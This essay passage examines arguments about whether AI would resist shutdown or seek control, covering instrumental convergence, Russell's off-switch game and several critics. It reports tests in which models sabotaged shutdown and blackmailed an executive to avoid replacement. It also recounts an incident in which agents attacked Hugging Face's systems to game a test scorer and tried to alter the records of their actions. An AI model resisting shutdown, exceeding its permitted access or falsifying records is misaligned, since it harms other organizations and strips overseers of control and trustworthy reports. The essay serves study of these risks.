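The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't imply that a machine would seek control, since a machine with a strange goal might be harmless. The standard argument therefore adds instrumental convergence.

1. An intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.
2. For most goals, a machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources.
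3. A capable machine would recognize this and try to secure these things.
4. People also need resources, and they can switch the machine off or change its goal.
5. So a machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from interfering, and a powerful enough machine would succeed.

Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his remark that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off if it could predict that no coffee would arrive afterwards. It wouldn't need to fear death or value its own existence.

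Russell used the example against LeCun in an online debate that followed the 2019 article. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. By disabling the switch, the robot raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%. If disabling the switch has no downside and delivering the coffee is the robot's only goal, a perfectly rational robot will do it. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In this example, a small safeguard would be enough: a penalty for touching the switch greater than 1% of the value of the coffee. It is much harder to write penalties for every harmful shortcut in the real world, especially those that nobody has thought of.

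Russell has also argued that a machine could have a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and three colleagues considered a robot that wants to do what its owner prefers but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the owner will approve it if it's good and switch the robot off if it's bad. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by letting the owner keep control of the switch.

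Whether a machine resists shutdown therefore depends on what it is trying to do and how certain it is about that, and intelligence alone does not make resistance inevitable. The game also assumes that the robot aims to satisfy its owner's preferences, and no one has a reliable way to train that aim into a machine.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both the claim that superintelligence would escape human control and the orthogonality thesis, as long as each is understood in the right way. But they think "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first it means general intelligence like that of humans, only greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the two claims can't be combined to show that AI threatens humanity's existence.

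The difference matters because people with general intelligence can question their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning, and lose on purpose. A chess program evaluates only the moves on the board, so it does not question whether winning is worthwhile or plan to take over the electricity supply.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that has become dangerous. To be a threat, it must be able to think things like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They ask why a machine that can think this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. The argument that it is a threat requires a machine that can think about everything except whether its goal is good, and Müller and Cannon find that limit arbitrary.

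The usual answer is that the machine could have this thought without being moved by it, because it would judge any goal by the goal it already has. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees that people would die if he took it. A machine that wants only to win at Go would likewise see that it would win less often if it cared about something else. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. Kant thought that reason itself can motivate people to act morally, while Hume thought that some desire is always necessary. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who answers that the machine would lack the motivation has to argue for it, and that this answer would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

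People do revise their goals, but often because of something else they already care about. A banker who quits to spend more time with her children already cared about them. A machine with a single goal would have no other concern to give it a reason to change. A machine with many learned concerns, as language models appear to have, might revise its goals as people do, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. A machine that reflected on ethics could find those arguments persuasive.

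Their criticism is a good reason to distrust the shortest version of the argument. It is less reassuring about takeover, because a machine would only need to be good at finding means across the domains that matter for control. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### What an agent with random desires would do

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also objects that people often treat the possibility of a hostile superintelligence as if it made one likely. Instrumental convergence is supposed to supply the missing reason to think one is likely. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how much support it provides, using decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random.

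A simplified example shows how such a tendency can arise. An agent ranks ten possible futures at random. In one of them people have switched it off, and if it keeps running it can choose any of the other nine. There is then a 90% chance that its favourite future is one in which it keeps running. But if chance determines which of the nine it gets, staying on is worth only their average. If good and bad futures are equally common, that average is as likely to be worse than shutdown as better. The agent has a general reason to keep running only if it can use the extra time to get what it wants.

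Gallow found that rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that give them more options later. The last two tendencies support part of Bostrom's argument, but Gallow found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. He concluded that the three tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. Controlling people would make some futures possible and rule out others, such as those that need people's willing cooperation.

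Defenders can answer that companies do not choose an AI's goals at random. They want systems that earn money, win contracts and finish long projects, and extra resources help with all of these. An agent with a random goal might only want a certain stone to stay where it is, but nobody would pay for that agent. This is a good answer to Gallow, but it makes the argument depend on how machines are trained. Training could also lead a machine to accept correction, and no calculation about all possible goals can predict whether it will.

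### Danger without much intelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with the critics that intelligence alone does not motivate anything. From this he concludes, unusually, that people fear the wrong machines. He thinks the nearer danger is a machine that behaves like a living thing, even if it is not clever.

Hossaini begins by contrasting viruses with bacteria. A virus does nothing outside a cell, but a bacterium takes in energy, maintains itself and reproduces, and so has agency in the biological sense. Evolution produced this kind of agency long before it produced intelligence. Slime moulds have solved a notoriously difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light, and bees can do simple counting tasks by the way they fly past a target, without any concept of number. As Hossaini puts it, "Dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs".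 A machine that could find its own energy and build its own replacements might likewise spread like an invasive species.

He proposes engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, energy audits to detect machines that have begun to do so, and plans for containing outbreaks of such machines, similar to plans for epidemics. Inspectors can measure energy much more easily than motives. But a rule against seeking energy would cover a solar-powered weather station, and it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were after information. Causing harm is also different from taking control, since an epidemic can kill millions of people without governing any of them.

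Heylighen dismisses the usual takeover stories but shares part of this concern. He warns that AI agents able to copy themselves with variations could evolve to spread as widely as possible, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then compete with people for electricity. This reverses the evolutionary argument by implying that machines could acquire selfish drives if people let them evolve.

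Christov-Moore and colleagues, by contrast, want engineers to deliberately give machines something like a survival drive. They expect that a vulnerable agent that has to sustain itself for a long time will try to keep its options open. Other agents can help it do that, so it would have a reason to protect them, and it might come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. But humans are vulnerable and mortal too, and they have fought wars as well as cared for each other. An agent that protects people because it depends on them may stop protecting them once it no longer needs them.

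### Tests of resistance to shutdown

By 2025, researchers could test trained models for the behaviour that Russell's coffee robot illustrates. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. In a later paper, the group reported more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Some models rarely or never interfered, but the highest rate was 97%, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

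Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models might have been confused rather than trying to preserve themselves. The instructions required a model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions too. Resistance fell sharply, but some models still resisted. Some also resisted more often when told they would never run again. That could indicate something like a concern for survival, but it could also be because models were trained on many stories in which a computer fights to survive.

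In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment with 16 models from several companies. In one version, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7% where it said it was a test.

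These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would resist in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke resistance. The models are also more than a year old. But the results refute the claim that a system without an evolved survival instinct will never try to avoid being switched off. In Palisade's basic test, a model had nothing to gain from staying on except the chance to finish some easy mathematics, so its situation was very similar to the coffee robot's. The test also shows that resistance depends heavily on training and wording, since a single sentence in the instructions made o3 resist far less often.

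### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately joined in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later allowed outside researchers to study what the agents had written as they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research, found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted means, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

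Nothing in this account resembles an urge to dominate. Some agents took risks that could have ended their own runs and made them fail their tasks, because the results might help other agents. A survival instinct would have led them to avoid those risks. Zador and LeCun were right about this, but the lack of such an instinct did not protect Hugging Face. The agents tried to gain access to another organization's computers because access looked useful for something else, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

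The findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence brings good values. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. They had enough common sense to see the problem, so Mitchell's objection to a machine too foolish to know better does not apply to them. They are closer to the case Müller and Cannon doubted, a system that has moral insight but lacks the motivation to act on it. Heylighen's claim that language models will give ethical answers by default may fit chatbots well, but it does not fit these agents.

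However, what an agent writes while it works may not accurately describe what causes its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on another AI model to read the records. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have presented the agents too favourably. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told them that the agents' training had sometimes required cooperation with other agents, which could explain why they were so ready to help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

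The agents also showed no sign of wanting lasting control. When Hugging Face shut them out, at least two of those still running decided to wait, and one of them assumed the service had a temporary fault. A creature fighting for its life would not behave this way, but this is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

### What a survival instinct would add

Training can evidently produce systems that pursue goals, get around obstacles and sometimes resist interference, all without hunger, fear or ambition. A machine's lack of biological drives is therefore almost irrelevant to whether it could have a reason to act against people. Jaeger may be right that such goals are not really the machine's own, but a company whose computers it attacks has the same problem either way.

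The critics' point still matters for how long a machine would keep resisting and how often it would start. In his debate with Russell, LeCun observed that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. An animal's reason to stay alive never ends this way. The takeover argument's conflict premise requires machines that hold on to control, but a system that wants only to pass a test has no use for control after the test. Two such systems would also not automatically be allies, since they could have different goals.

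This protection depends on the tasks people assign. Fetching coffee has an end, but increasing a company's profits or defending a country's networks does not, and an agent with a job like that would always have a reason to keep running. Companies have strong incentives to offer agents that do such work for months without supervision.

Because a model has no evolved drives, engineers also have an advantage that animal breeders never had. Breeding wolves into dogs took thousands of years, but developers can retrain a model within months and test it in many thousands of situations before releasing it. This helps only if they can tell whether a model has stopped looking for ways around its limits or has only learned to avoid being caught. The agents in July were already looking for ways to alter the records of their actions, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than the people in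 charge.
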